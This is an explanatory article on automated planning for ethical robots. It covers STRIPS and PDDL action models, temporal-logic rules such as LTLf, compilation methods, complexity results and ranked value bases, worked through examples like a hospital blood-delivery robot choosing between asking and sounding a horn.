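# Expressive automated planning for robots that make ethical choices under formal constraints

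## What does a planner do, and where can ethics enter?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs, called planners, that compute a sequence of actions, called a plan, leading from a given situation to a desired one. Engineers have applied planners to freight logistics, video games and a NASA deep-space mission. When a robot works among people, a plan can reach its goal and still frighten a bystander, break a promise or endanger a patient. Ethical planning tries to address this by writing moral considerations in a formal language and using them to reject or rank plans. How far this can go depends partly on the expressiveness of the language, meaning the range of conditions it can state, and on how much computation the extra conditions require.

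The field began with a robot. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wanted to give some autonomy to a wheeled machine called Shakey, and in 1971 they produced a planner for it named STRIPS. Shakey's actions included moving between locations, pushing objects and unblocking doors. The name STRIPS now mostly refers to the planner's input language, which Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, present in its modern form. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has a precondition (the facts that must hold before anyone can take it) and an effect (the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false). Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

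$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{del}(a)$ holds the facts that $a$ makes false and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ those that it makes true. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is then a sequence of actions in which every precondition holds when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a father whose daughter's birthday present is waiting at the post office. His plan has four steps: go to the post office, pick up the present, go home, and wrap it. Picking up the present has the precondition that he and the present are in the same place, so he can't do that first.

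Most planners today read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers created for the first International Planning Competition in 1998. PDDL separates the domain description, which contains the action model written with variables ("an agent goes from one place to another"), from the problem description, which lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The same domain description can be used for many problems. Though the description is compact, it can represent a very large number of concrete actions. In an example from Aiello and Georgievski, a single "load" action stands for 45 million of them when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

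Classical planning, the basic form, assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that only the robot changes the world. None of these assumptions holds in a hospital corridor, but they are a reasonable place to start because the ethical difficulties arise even when all three hold.

### A robot with two plans

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that carries blood around a hospital, mostly between storage areas and sometimes to surgery. People are standing in its way, and it can either ask them to move and wait until they do, or sound a loud air-horn. The action model is small enough to give in full.

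| Action | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|
| move | destination, if the way is clear | |
| ask | delayed | blocked |
| horn | annoyed; also dangerous, if the robot is near the operating theatre | blocked |

One detail departs from STRIPS. There, an action whose precondition fails is simply unavailable. Grandi and colleagues put the conditions on the effects instead, so the robot may try to move while somebody stands in front of it, and nothing happens. PDDL can express this as well, and in PDDL the horn would look like this:

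```
(:action horn
  :parameters ()
  :effect (and (not (blocked)) (annoyed)
               (when (theatre) (dangerous))))
```

Suppose the robot starts blocked and far from the theatre. The simplest way to find a plan is forward search, which applies each available action to the initial state, then to each resulting state, and so on until a state satisfies the goal. If the robot first tries to move, it stays blocked; if it asks, it is delayed; if it uses the horn, it annoys someone. None of the resulting states contains "destination". The three actions allow nine two-step sequences, two of which reach the destination. Their traces follow.

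| Plan | Initial state | After the first action | After move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ask, move) | blocked | delayed | delayed, destination |
| (horn, move) | blocked | annoyed | annoyed, destination |

Both plans reach the destination in two steps, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return whichever it generates first. If it tries actions in alphabetical order, the robot asks, but if "ask" were renamed "request", the robot would sound its horn instead. Moving the scene next to the operating theatre doesn't break the tie. The second trace now also contains "dangerous", but the goal specifies only the destination, and the plan still has two steps.

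### What STRIPS cannot express

Three of the facts in this model, "delayed", "annoyed" and "dangerous", record what the robot has done. No action deletes them, so they remain in the final state. Grandi and colleagues include them to keep track of the robot's conduct. In plain STRIPS, the goal is a condition on the final state alone, so such records are also the only way to include conduct in the goal. This works for a rule like "never annoy anyone", provided that the designer foresees every way the robot could annoy people and marks each one by hand.

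STRIPS is clumsy at expressing rules about time. For example, a household might have a rule that in cold weather, a robot must shut the outside door immediately after opening it. A robot that opens the door, delivers a parcel across the yard and shuts the door on its way back ends in the same state as one that shuts it immediately. A STRIPS goal describes only the final state, so it can't distinguish between them. Temporal formulas can state the rule directly because they describe the whole trace.

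In Bolander's example, the father must not let his daughter see him with the parcel, because the present is a surprise. A STRIPS fact can record where the parcel is, but the language has no general way to express what the daughter knows about it or what the father doesn't know (he may be unsure which of two local post offices has it). A designer could add a fact called "daughter knows", which would work for one secret and one person but become impractical once the plan depended on what she thinks he thinks.

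STRIPS also has no way to represent duties. An action is either available or unavailable, so the model can't mark one as possible but forbidden. For example, a library may require borrowers to return books by Friday and fine those who are late. If the designer bans lateness by removing late returns from the action model, no fine can ever fall due, but if late returns stay in, nothing marks them as a breach.

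The language also doesn't distinguish means from side effects. A mugger who twists someone's arm needs the pain to get the wallet, while the pain a dentist causes by pulling a tooth is only a side effect. Many people think this difference matters morally, but "pain" would appear the same way in both lists of effects. The air-horn has the same ambiguity. People may step aside because the noise is unpleasant or because they realize a robot is coming, but the action model lists the clear path and the annoyance with no link between them.

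### Where a moral rule can go

A designer who wants the blood robot to behave well can change the action model, the goal, the search, or how the planner compares finished plans.

Changing the action model is the bluntest option. If the horn has the precondition "not near the theatre", no plan will ever contain a blast there, and any standard planner can enforce the ban without modification. But the ban is absolute, so if the person in the way is wearing headphones and can't hear the robot ask, the robot may have no plan left. The action model contains moral judgements even without a ban, since somebody had to decide that annoyance was worth recording and that a horn near surgery is dangerous. No later stage can weigh an effect that the model omits. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) raises a similar concern about HERA, a project that tests actions against several ethical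 principles, because a person has to build its causal models beforehand and the robot cannot revise them when circumstances change.

The designer can set the goal to "destination and not annoyed", which eliminates (horn, move) and keeps (ask, move). But suppose the delivery is urgent and the designer adds "not delayed". In this model, asking always causes delay, the horn always annoys, and nothing else clears the path. No plan meets the goal, so the planner reports failure and the robot stays in the corridor with the blood. Classical planning requires a plan to satisfy every part of the goal, which is a poor fit for moral considerations that compete. One solution is to rank the values by priority.

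Intervening in the search means discarding a partial plan as soon as it breaks a rule, or giving each action a numerical penalty and looking for the plan with the lowest total. If the penalties are 1 for moving, 2 for asking and 5 for using the horn, then (ask, move) is better than the plan with the horn, because it totals 3 rather than 6. Penalties avoid the deadlock, but they allow any consideration to be outweighed by another. If the penalty for delay is high enough, the horn becomes the better choice, even beside the operating theatre. Vanderelst and Winfield used numbers similarly in an experiment with a small humanoid robot, which Nallur describes. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicted the results of the robot's next action and attached a penalty to any breach of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, with the heaviest penalty for harm to a human. When it predicted a breach,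 it interrupted the robot and set new goals. Nallur considers this arrangement fragile because one typing error in the penalties could reverse the robot's priorities.

Finally, the planner can work as usual and a separate procedure can judge the finished plans on ethical grounds. The simplest such procedure is a governor, a module that approves or vetoes each plan. According to Nallur, early governors built on formal logic had trouble with even simple contradictions between rules. In work on an autonomous aircraft, Dennis and colleagues went beyond a veto and used model checking (an exhaustive mathematical check of a system's possible behaviours) to prove that the selected plan violated as few ethical concerns as possible. Grandi and colleagues also compare finished plans, by the ranked values each one satisfies.

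In a case like the blood robot's, comparing plans seems the most natural place for ethics to enter. The whole trace is available, so delay and annoyance both count, and the designer needs neither an absolute ban nor a fixed rate for trading one against the other. But comparison can only choose among the plans it is given, so the method needs a planner that returns several. If the planner stops after finding (horn, move), there is nothing to compare that plan with.

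### How hard it is to find a plan

Wherever ethics enters, the robot still has to find plans, which is extremely hard in the worst case. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how the time or memory needed to answer a yes-or-no question grows with the length of the question's description. For planning, the basic question is whether a plan exists.

The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Questions in P are usually treated as feasible to answer. Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans is in P, because a computer can replay both, check each value against each trace, and determine which plan does better.

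NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof is hard. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, but anyone who has such a group can prove the answer is "yes" by showing it. The class co-NP contains the questions for which a "no" has such a proof. "Is Facebook free of such groups?" is in co-NP because a single group proves the answer is "no". Questions about whether something holds in every case often take this form. As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether P and NP are different, though Fortnow and most of the field believe they are.

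PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Limiting memory is less restrictive than limiting time because "You can reuse space, but you can't reuse time," as the computer scientist Ryan Williams puts it in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025). A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

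The proof has two halves. One shows that modest memory is enough, which is surprising because both the number of states and the length of a plan can be enormous. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ possible states. The blood robot's six facts give 64, only seven of which it can reach from its starting point in the corridor, but a hundred facts give about $10^{30}$. If twenty switches are wired as a binary counter, so that the only available action is to add one, getting from all off to all on takes 1,048,575 steps.

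Bylander's method determines whether a plan exists without writing the plan down. To decide whether state B is reachable from state A in at most $N$ steps, it checks, for every possible halfway state C, whether C is reachable from A in half the steps and B from C in the other half. It splits each of these checks in the same way until only single steps remain. The computer has to remember only the chain of checks it is currently working on, and halving keeps that chain short. For a hundred facts, the chain is about a hundred checks long and fits in a few kilobytes. The running time would be impractically long, but PSPACE limits only memory.

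The other half of the proof shows that planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Any computation that uses limited memory can be written as a planning problem. The facts describe the contents of each memory cell, the machine's position and its internal state, and each action simulates one elementary step. A plan that reaches the goal then corresponds to a run of the machine that ends in "yes". A fast method for every planning problem would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, although as of May 2025 nobody had proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

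Planning can remain hard even when the actions are simple. Bylander showed that it stays PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The exact complexity is still unknown when actions are limited to one precondition and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) searched for the longest plan that such a problem can require and found 29 actions for five facts and 39 for six. Confirming the second number took about two weeks on one processor core.

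These are worst cases, and the blood robot's problem is far from one. In its action model, no change is ever undone, so a cleared path stays clear and annoyance is permanent. Because each fact changes at most once, a shortest plan can't have more steps than there are facts, which puts the question in NP. Aiello and Georgievski point out that worst-case results may reveal little about the problems people pose in practice, which is why the field also tests planners on benchmarks. Bylander's worry still applies for anyone who wants guarantees, since a robot in a corridor doesn't have time for an intractable computation.

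A more expressive language need not make planning harder. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves that plan existence remains PSPACE-complete for a family of languages richer than STRIPS. Other additions can make plan existence undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case and always finish. Classical planning is decidable because it has finitely many states, but a language that can keep generating new objects may have infinitely many. A search can then still be guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. If none exists, it may run forever, and someone watching the robot wait has no general way to tell whether it will eventually find a plan.

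## How can a planner follow rules about time and order?

A rule such as "shut the outside door immediately after opening it" is a condition on the whole trace, so a planner can enforce it only if its input language can express such conditions. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs. Many of those programs should run forever, so the original formulas describe infinite traces, but a plan ends. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied the version for finite traces, which they call LTLf.

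### The language LTLf

An LTLf formula combines facts using "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and two temporal operators, $\mathsf{X}$ ("next") and $\mathsf{U}$ ("until"). A fact on its own is a formula. Putting "not" or $\mathsf{X}$ in front of a formula gives another formula, and so does joining two formulas with "and" or $\mathsf{U}$.

Whether a formula is true depends on the position in the trace. For a trace $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a position $i$:

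- $p$ is true at $i$ if the fact $p$ belongs to $s_i$.
- $\neg\varphi$ and $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ have their ordinary meanings.
- $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is true at $i$ if $i < n$ and $\varphi$ is true at $i+1$.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ is true at $i$ if $\varphi_2$ is true at some position $j$ with $i \le j \le n$, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

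A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Most everyday rules need only two abbreviations. "Eventually $\varphi$" is $\mathsf{F}\varphi = \top\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, where $\top$ is true everywhere. "Always $\varphi$" is $\mathsf{G}\varphi = \neg(\top\,\mathsf{U}\,\neg\varphi)$, meaning $\varphi$ never becomes false. The blood robot's trace should satisfy $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{destination}$ and, if possible, $\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{annoyed}$.

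"Until" suits rules about permission, but it also requires that permission eventually be given. The formula $\neg\mathit{inside}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{invited}$ keeps a robot out of a patient's room until someone invites it in, but a robot that waits outside all day without an invitation violates the formula. The designer probably wants "weak until", which lets the robot stay outside forever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, define it as $(\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2) \vee \mathsf{G}\varphi_1$.

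Even specialists make mistakes in these short formulas. Grandi and colleagues print the definition of "always" without its inner negation, as $\neg(\top\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi)$. Under that definition, the blood robot's most important value, $\mathsf{G}\neg\mathit{dangerous}$, would require danger in every state. Their worked example uses the operator in its normal sense, so this is only a misprint. Their clause for "until", unlike De Giacomo and Vardi's, doesn't require $\varphi_1$ to hold at the current position, so a robot that starts in the patient's room could still satisfy the permission rule.

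Some formulas change their meaning when the trace is finite. Over an infinite trace, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{charged}$ means that the robot's battery is full infinitely often, but over a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that the battery is full in the last state. They also show that LTLf can't express some simple patterns, such as "the trace has an even number of states". They propose a richer logic, LDLf, that can express these patterns, and reasoning in it is in the same complexity class as reasoning in LTLf.

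### The door rule, step by step

Let *open* be the fact that the door is open. The rule that a door must be shut at the step after the robot opens it is then

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{open} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\neg\mathit{open}).$$

For a rule that applies only in cold weather, *open* on the left becomes $\mathit{cold} \wedge \mathit{open}$.

A program can check the rule with a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace one state at a time and is always in one of a few modes (usually called "states", but renamed here to avoid confusion with states of the world). This rule needs three modes: *clear*, when nothing is outstanding; *due*, when the door is open and must be shut next; and *broken*, which the automaton can never leave. It starts in *clear* and reads the initial state first.

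| Current mode | If the door is shut in the state it reads | If the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | due |
| due | clear | broken |
| broken | broken | broken |

The trace satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in *clear*.

Suppose a household robot has to let the cat out and water the plants. Its actions are "open" (which also lets the cat out), "close" and "water". Three of its possible plans are quite different.

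| Plan | Door in each state | Mode after each state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (open, close, water) | shut, open, shut, shut | clear, due, clear, clear | obeys |
| (open, water, close) | shut, open, open, shut | clear, due, broken, broken | violates |
| (water, open) | shut, shut, open | clear, clear, due | violates, but only just |

The two longer plans end in the same state, with the cat out, the plants watered and the door shut.

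In (water, open), the robot opens the door at the last step. There is no next state, so $\mathsf{X}\neg\mathit{open}$ is false and the plan violates the rule. X is a "strong" next because it requires a next state to exist. De Giacomo and colleagues also define a "weak" next, $\neg\mathsf{X}\neg\varphi$, which requires $\varphi$ in the next state only if there is one. With weak next, a plan may also end in *due*, so (water, open) obeys the rule. This plan is shorter than any plan that shuts the door, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan could return it and leave the door open, letting in the cold.

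The strong rule contains $\mathsf{X}\neg\mathit{open}$ and the weak one contains $\neg\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{open}$, which are equivalent over infinite traces but not over finite ones. De Giacomo and colleagues found the same problem in Declare, a library of rule patterns for business processes. One pattern is meant to stop two tasks from running one after the other, but over finite traces, the standard formula also stops the first task from being the last in the process.

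Strong next is the right choice for the door, because the door stays open after the plan ends. But it doesn't suit every rule. If a robot must keep the heating on at the step after any cold step, strong next rejects every plan that ends in cold weather, even if the heating is on throughout. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) instead treats the last state as repeating forever, which gives the intuitive answer for both the door and the heating.

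### Searching with a rule

The most direct method is to search over pairs of a world state and an automaton mode. The set of these pairs is called the product. The cat problem has eight combinations of facts and three modes, so there are at most 24 pairs. The two longer plans now end in different pairs, one with *clear* and the other with *broken*. The search can discard a pair as soon as its mode is *broken*.

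Another method, called progression, needs no automaton. Bacchus and Kabanza built it into a planner called TLPlan, which rewrites the formula after each state into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. If $\varphi$ is the door rule and the door is shut, $\varphi$ stays as it is. If the door is open, it becomes

$$\neg\mathit{open} \wedge \varphi.$$

If the door is still open in the next state, the new formula reduces to "false", and TLPlan abandons that branch. For formulas without quantifiers such as "for every door", the time per state grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

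Progression never rejects a partial plan that could still satisfy the rule, but it can also keep one that has no way left to satisfy it. If the robot has to recharge eventually and has just broken its only charger, the formula still contains "eventually charged", so TLPlan keeps searching. The published algorithm can also miss a violation in the plan's final state, because it tests the goal before it progresses the formula through the current state. It could return (open, water), in which the door is open for two states in a row. This matters little for TLPlan's original purpose, which was to speed up the search with advice about promising plans. But a planner that enforces ethical rules would need a final check, and Bacchus and Kabanza mention one they had described elsewhere.

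### Turning a rule into an ordinary planning problem

Compilation puts the automaton into the action model, so that any standard planner can enforce the rule without knowing that it exists. Each mode becomes a fact, and each action gets extra effects that update the mode. In the cat problem, watering becomes:

```
(:action water
  :parameters ()
  :effect (and (watered)
               (when (due) (and (broken) (not (due))))))
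```

The initial state and the goal both gain the fact "clear". The extra facts resemble the blood robot's "annoyed" and "delayed", but a program generates them from the formula, so nobody has to foresee every way of breaking the rule.

The automaton reads the state after an action, but an effect's condition refers to the state before the action. The compiler therefore uses regression to work out what must be true before the action for a condition to hold afterwards. Watering doesn't affect the door, so the door will be open afterwards if and only if it is open now, which is always the case in the mode *due*.

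Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, tested compilation on 16 problems with a moving robot. They gave the compiled problems to FF, a planner that estimates how far each state is from the goal and searches the most promising states first. FF solved 13 problems, while TLPlan solved 10 and ran out of memory on the rest. On the tenth problem, FF took 0.07 seconds and TLPlan took 17.5. But FF's plan had 32 actions and TLPlan's had 14, and handwritten advice cut TLPlan's time to 0.4 seconds. Compilation helped most with "eventually" rules, where progression can't guide the search.

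The automaton can be far larger than the formula. A rule that lists $n$ things to do in any order needs about $2^n$ modes, because the automaton must track which of them the robot has done. Baier and McIlraith avoid this by building a small automaton for each item and requiring all of them to accept.

A planner for a robot arm must choose grasps and paths as well as actions. Some planners generate these during the search, so a compiler can't list them in advance. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) puts the automaton into the general action descriptions, so that it also covers objects that appear later. Every plan starts with a "valid" token, which the goal requires. Any violation deletes the token, and no action can restore it. The planner can therefore drop a branch that breaks a rule before spending time calculating arm movements.

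The more obvious design is to give actions preconditions that block them when they would violate a rule. When Zaman and Neary tried this in three test environments, the planner ran out of time in two with only a few rules, and in the third it used up its three gigabytes of memory before the search began. Standard planners split an action with a complicated precondition into many copies with simple ones, and the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

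### Rules and preferences in PDDL3

Most designers would rather not write temporal logic. In 2006, the International Planning Competition adopted PDDL3, a version of PDDL with ready-made constraints on the trace. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines these constraints as follows.

| Constraint | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
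| always A | A holds in every state | the fire exit is clear |
| sometime A | A holds in at least one state | the robot visits the ward |
| at-most-once A | A holds during at most one unbroken stretch | the patient is awake |
| sometime-before A B | if A ever holds, B holds in an earlier state | A: blood sample taken; B: patient has consented |
| sometime-after A B | whenever A holds, B holds then or later | A: alarm sounded; B: nurse informed |

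None of these five can express the door rule, which depends on whether a state in the trace lasts one step or two. Each of the five has the same truth value in both cases. PDDL3 has other constraints with numerical limits, and in the translation that De Giacomo and colleagues give, "always-within 1 open (not open)" is equivalent to the door rule. However, many compilers support only the five in the table.

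PDDL3 also lets a designer mark constraints and goals as preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) addresses problems where a plan can't achieve every goal. An example on Planning.wiki sets a penalty of 10 for failing to visit London before Glasgow and 5 if the lorry doesn't finish at its depot. These are the numerical penalties of the previous section applied to whole traces, and they have the same drawback, which a ranked value base avoids.

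Two recent benchmarks test how well compilers handle such rules. Mantenoglou and colleagues generated 280 problems from the domains of the latest planning competition and limited each planner run to 30 minutes. Zaman and Neary used 30 problems with up to 128 constraints each and a three-minute limit.

| Compiler | Solved, of 280 (Mantenoglou and colleagues) | Solved, of 30 (Zaman and Neary) |
|---|---|---|
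| LCC (2025) | 246 | 22 |
| TCORE (2021) | 245 | 30 |
| LiftedTCORE (2025) | 238 | 22 |
| Baier and McIlraith's automata (2006) | 158 | 30 |
| Zaman and Neary's token method (2026) | not tested | 30 |

The total of 158 understates how well the automata did, because that compiler couldn't process two of the seven domains. On the 200 problems it could process, LCC solved 173. Otherwise, performance depends on whether a problem has many objects or many rules. TCORE writes out every action for every combination of objects, which produced up to 411,000 actions in one problem, whereas LCC and LiftedTCORE keep the general descriptions and averaged seven or eight actions. This saves time and memory when there are many objects, but it is a disadvantage when there are many rules, because every general action needs conditions for almost every rule. In Zaman and Neary's test, LCC and LiftedTCORE failed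 in the storage domain whenever there was more than one constraint. A household robot with a long list of rules may therefore do better with the older compilers.

### What temporal rules cost in the worst case

If every action has a single outcome, temporal rules don't move planning into a harder complexity class. Grandi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan satisfies all of a robot's values, written in LTLf, is PSPACE-complete, just like plan existence in STRIPS. Their proof skips a step by treating the temporal formula as an ordinary goal in Bylander's problem, but the result is correct. An automaton for the formula can have exponentially many modes, but a list of subformulas is enough to describe each one, so a program can generate modes as needed and keep only the current mode and world state in memory.

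If actions can have several outcomes, the robot needs a strategy that chooses each action based on what has happened so far. For example, a door might jam, or a visitor might walk through it. The strategy must satisfy the rule in every case. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, proved that a general form of this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. The hardest cases therefore take doubly exponential time, on the order of $2^{2^n}$ for a formula of length $n$, which is about 18 billion billion when $n = 6$. Planning with uncertain outcomes and temporal rules is a special case of this problem, so it is no harder.

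The extra computation comes from the automaton. When actions have single outcomes, the planner can use a nondeterministic automaton, which can guess how the trace will continue because the planner decides that. When outcomes are uncertain, a guess can be wrong, so the planner needs a deterministic automaton that tracks every possibility. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the nondeterministic one. In *FOND Planning for LTLf and PLTLf Goals*, Fuggitti (2020) builds the deterministic automaton with existing software and compiles it into PDDL for planners that can handle uncertain outcomes.

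One way to reduce the computation is to write rules in the past tense. The formula then describes the plan backwards from its last state, and the door rule becomes "whenever the door was open in the previous state, it is shut in this one, and it is shut now". The final clause makes explicit that the door must be shut when the plan ends. According to *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, computing the deterministic automaton for such a formula is exponentially easier than for an LTLf formula. When each action has a single outcome, *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a compilation whose size grows only polynomially. Many moral rules are easy to phrase this way, for example "never take a blood sample unless the patient has consented".

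### Durations and deadlines

LTLf measures time in steps, and a step can last a second or an hour. This makes "immediately" depend on how the designer divides the work into actions. If a robot needs one step to open a door and another to drive through it, the door rule stops it from going outside, because driving through leaves the door open. If the designer combines driving through and shutting the door into one action, the robot obeys the rule, even if the door stays open for a minute.

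PDDL2.1, the language of the 2002 competition, added actions with durations. These actions can have conditions that must hold at the start, at the end or throughout, and they can change facts both when they start and when they end. Actions can also overlap, so one robot can hold a door open while another carries a tray through. The planner has to decide when each action starts as well as which actions to take.

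When actions have durations, the action model can include the effect of missing a deadline. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) includes a problem in which a boat must rescue people before a deadline, after which it can no longer save them. The method translates overlapping actions into a model in which time advances in small, equal ticks. A planner using this translation solved more of the test problems that required both overlapping actions and numerical reasoning than any of six planners designed for durations. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) instead uses landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. If a deadline leaves too little time to reach one of them, no plan can succeed.

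Signal temporal logic puts clock time into the formulas themselves. Its operators carry intervals, so a door rule with a limit of ten seconds is

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{open} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}_{[0,10]}\neg\mathit{open}).$$

The formulas can also refer to measurements that vary continuously, such as a robot's speed or its distance from a person. A program can then calculate by how much the robot obeys or breaks a rule. Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and its distances during a delivery are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.9 metres. Its margin is the smallest distance minus the limit, or 0.2 metres. A negative margin would mean that the robot broke the rule, and a margin further below zero would mean a worse violation.

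Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is poorly suited to values that a robot can satisfy by degrees. Margins are one way to express such values. But when a formula joins two requirements with "and", the standard calculation takes the smaller margin. If one requirement concerns distance and the other noise, this compares metres with decibels, so the designer has to decide how many decibels should count as much as a metre.

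## What should a robot do when its values cannot all be satisfied?

When somebody blocks the blood robot's way, every plan causes delay or annoyance. Grandi and colleagues define such situations precisely and give a method for choosing which values to give up.

### Moral conflicts and contractions

A moral problem consists of a set of values written in LTLf, an action model and an initial state. It is a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all the values. "Moral" has a loose sense, since the values can include ordinary good practice such as "do not leave doors open".

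The blood robot has a conflict only while someone is blocking it. Other conflicts don't depend on the initial state. For example, a robot with a noisy motor can't stay silent if it must spend time both in the ward and elsewhere, wherever it starts. Grandi and colleagues call this a physical conflict. A logical conflict remains even if the robot's actions change, such as the one between "the door is always shut" and "the door is open at some point". A designer can find a logical conflict by examining the formulas alone, before anyone builds the robot.

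A robot in a conflict can drop some of its values until a plan can satisfy the rest. The result is called a contraction. This doesn't narrow the choice much, because the values that any plan happens to satisfy form a contraction. A robot should give up as little as possible, and Grandi and colleagues define this in two ways:

- A contraction is minimal by inclusion if no other contraction keeps all the same values and at least one more.
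- It is minimal by counting if no other contraction keeps a larger number of values.

Neither definition accounts for how important each value is. If a robot has to choose between "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", dropping either one gives a minimal contraction. The robot therefore needs a ranking of its values.

### Two ways to compare plans

A ranked value base is a list of sets $(\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_m)$, where $\Omega_1$ holds the most important values. Let $\mathrm{Sat}_k(\pi)$ be the set of values in $\Omega_k$ that plan $\pi$ satisfies. Both orderings compare plans one level at a time, starting with $\Omega_1$.

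- **Inclusion:** $\pi_2$ is better than $\pi_1$ if, at the first level where the two sets differ, $\mathrm{Sat}_k(\pi_1) \subset \mathrm{Sat}_k(\pi_2)$.
- **Counting:** $\pi_2$ is better than $\pi_1$ if, at the first level where the sizes of the sets differ, $|\mathrm{Sat}_k(\pi_1)| < |\mathrm{Sat}_k(\pi_2)|$.

Suppose a care robot has three values at the same level: let the patient sleep, deliver the evening medicine, and refill the water jug. Going into the room wakes the patient. Staying out therefore satisfies the first value, and going in satisfies the other two. Going in is better if plans are compared by the number of values they satisfy. Under set inclusion, neither plan is better, because neither satisfies all the values that the other does.

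When one set of values contains another, counting gives the same ranking as inclusion, because the containing set is also larger. Counting can also rank sets when neither contains the other, but the result depends on how the designer divides up the values. If the designer merges "medicine" and "water" into a single value called "evening care", the care robot's plans tie at one each.

If two plans tie by counting, the robot compares them on the next level of values. A care robot that also has a low-priority value of saving its battery will therefore stay out of the room. Under inclusion, the battery makes no difference. Grandi and colleagues describe lower-ranked values as tiebreakers, but by their definition of inclusion, a lower level matters only when both plans satisfy exactly the same values above it. The care robot's two plans don't, so both remain non-dominated, and something outside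 the ranking has to choose between them.

### The blood robot's choice

The blood robot has two values. The more important one is never to do anything dangerous, and the other is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to do so without delay. Grandi and colleagues insert the goals into the ranking as a separate level, at a position set by a number called the morality level. At morality level 3, the goals come third, below both values.

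| Value or goal | (ask, move) | (horn, move), far from the theatre | (horn, move), near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | yes | yes | no |
| Never annoying | yes | no | no |
| Reach the destination | yes | yes | yes |
| Reach it without delay | no | yes | yes |

Far from the theatre, neither plan is dangerous, so the choice depends on the next consideration in the ranking. At morality level 3, that is annoyance, so the robot asks. At level 2, which might represent an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the goals come before annoyance. The robot uses the horn because that satisfies both goals, while asking satisfies only one. Near the theatre, using the horn is dangerous, and both rankings put avoiding danger first, so the robot asks at either level.

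At morality level 1, the robot would put the goals first and use the horn even beside the theatre. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3.

The morality level is a coarse control because it moves all the goals together. Suppose the person in the way can't hear the robot ask. Grandi and colleagues count any sequence of actions as a plan, including doing nothing. Doing nothing annoys nobody, so at level 3 the robot doesn't deliver the blood. At level 2 it uses the horn, but it would also do so when asking would have delayed it by only a few seconds.

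Splitting the goals solves this. If the ranking is "never dangerous, reach the destination, never annoying, no delay", the robot asks anyone who can hear, uses the horn on anyone who can't, and waits if the horn would be dangerous. The value base allows such a ranking, but no setting of the morality level produces it from the original one.

A ranking also makes choices easy to explain. Whenever one plan is better than another, the reason lies in a single level of the ranking, so the operator can learn, for example, that the robot asked instead of sounding its horn because the horn would have annoyed someone. Grandi and colleagues suggest that this simplicity could help the public accept ethical robots.

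### How hard it is to find the best plan

Grandi and colleagues show that checking a contraction or looking for a better plan is as hard as detecting a conflict, and that only comparing two given plans is easy.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is one given plan at least as good as another, by inclusion? | in P |
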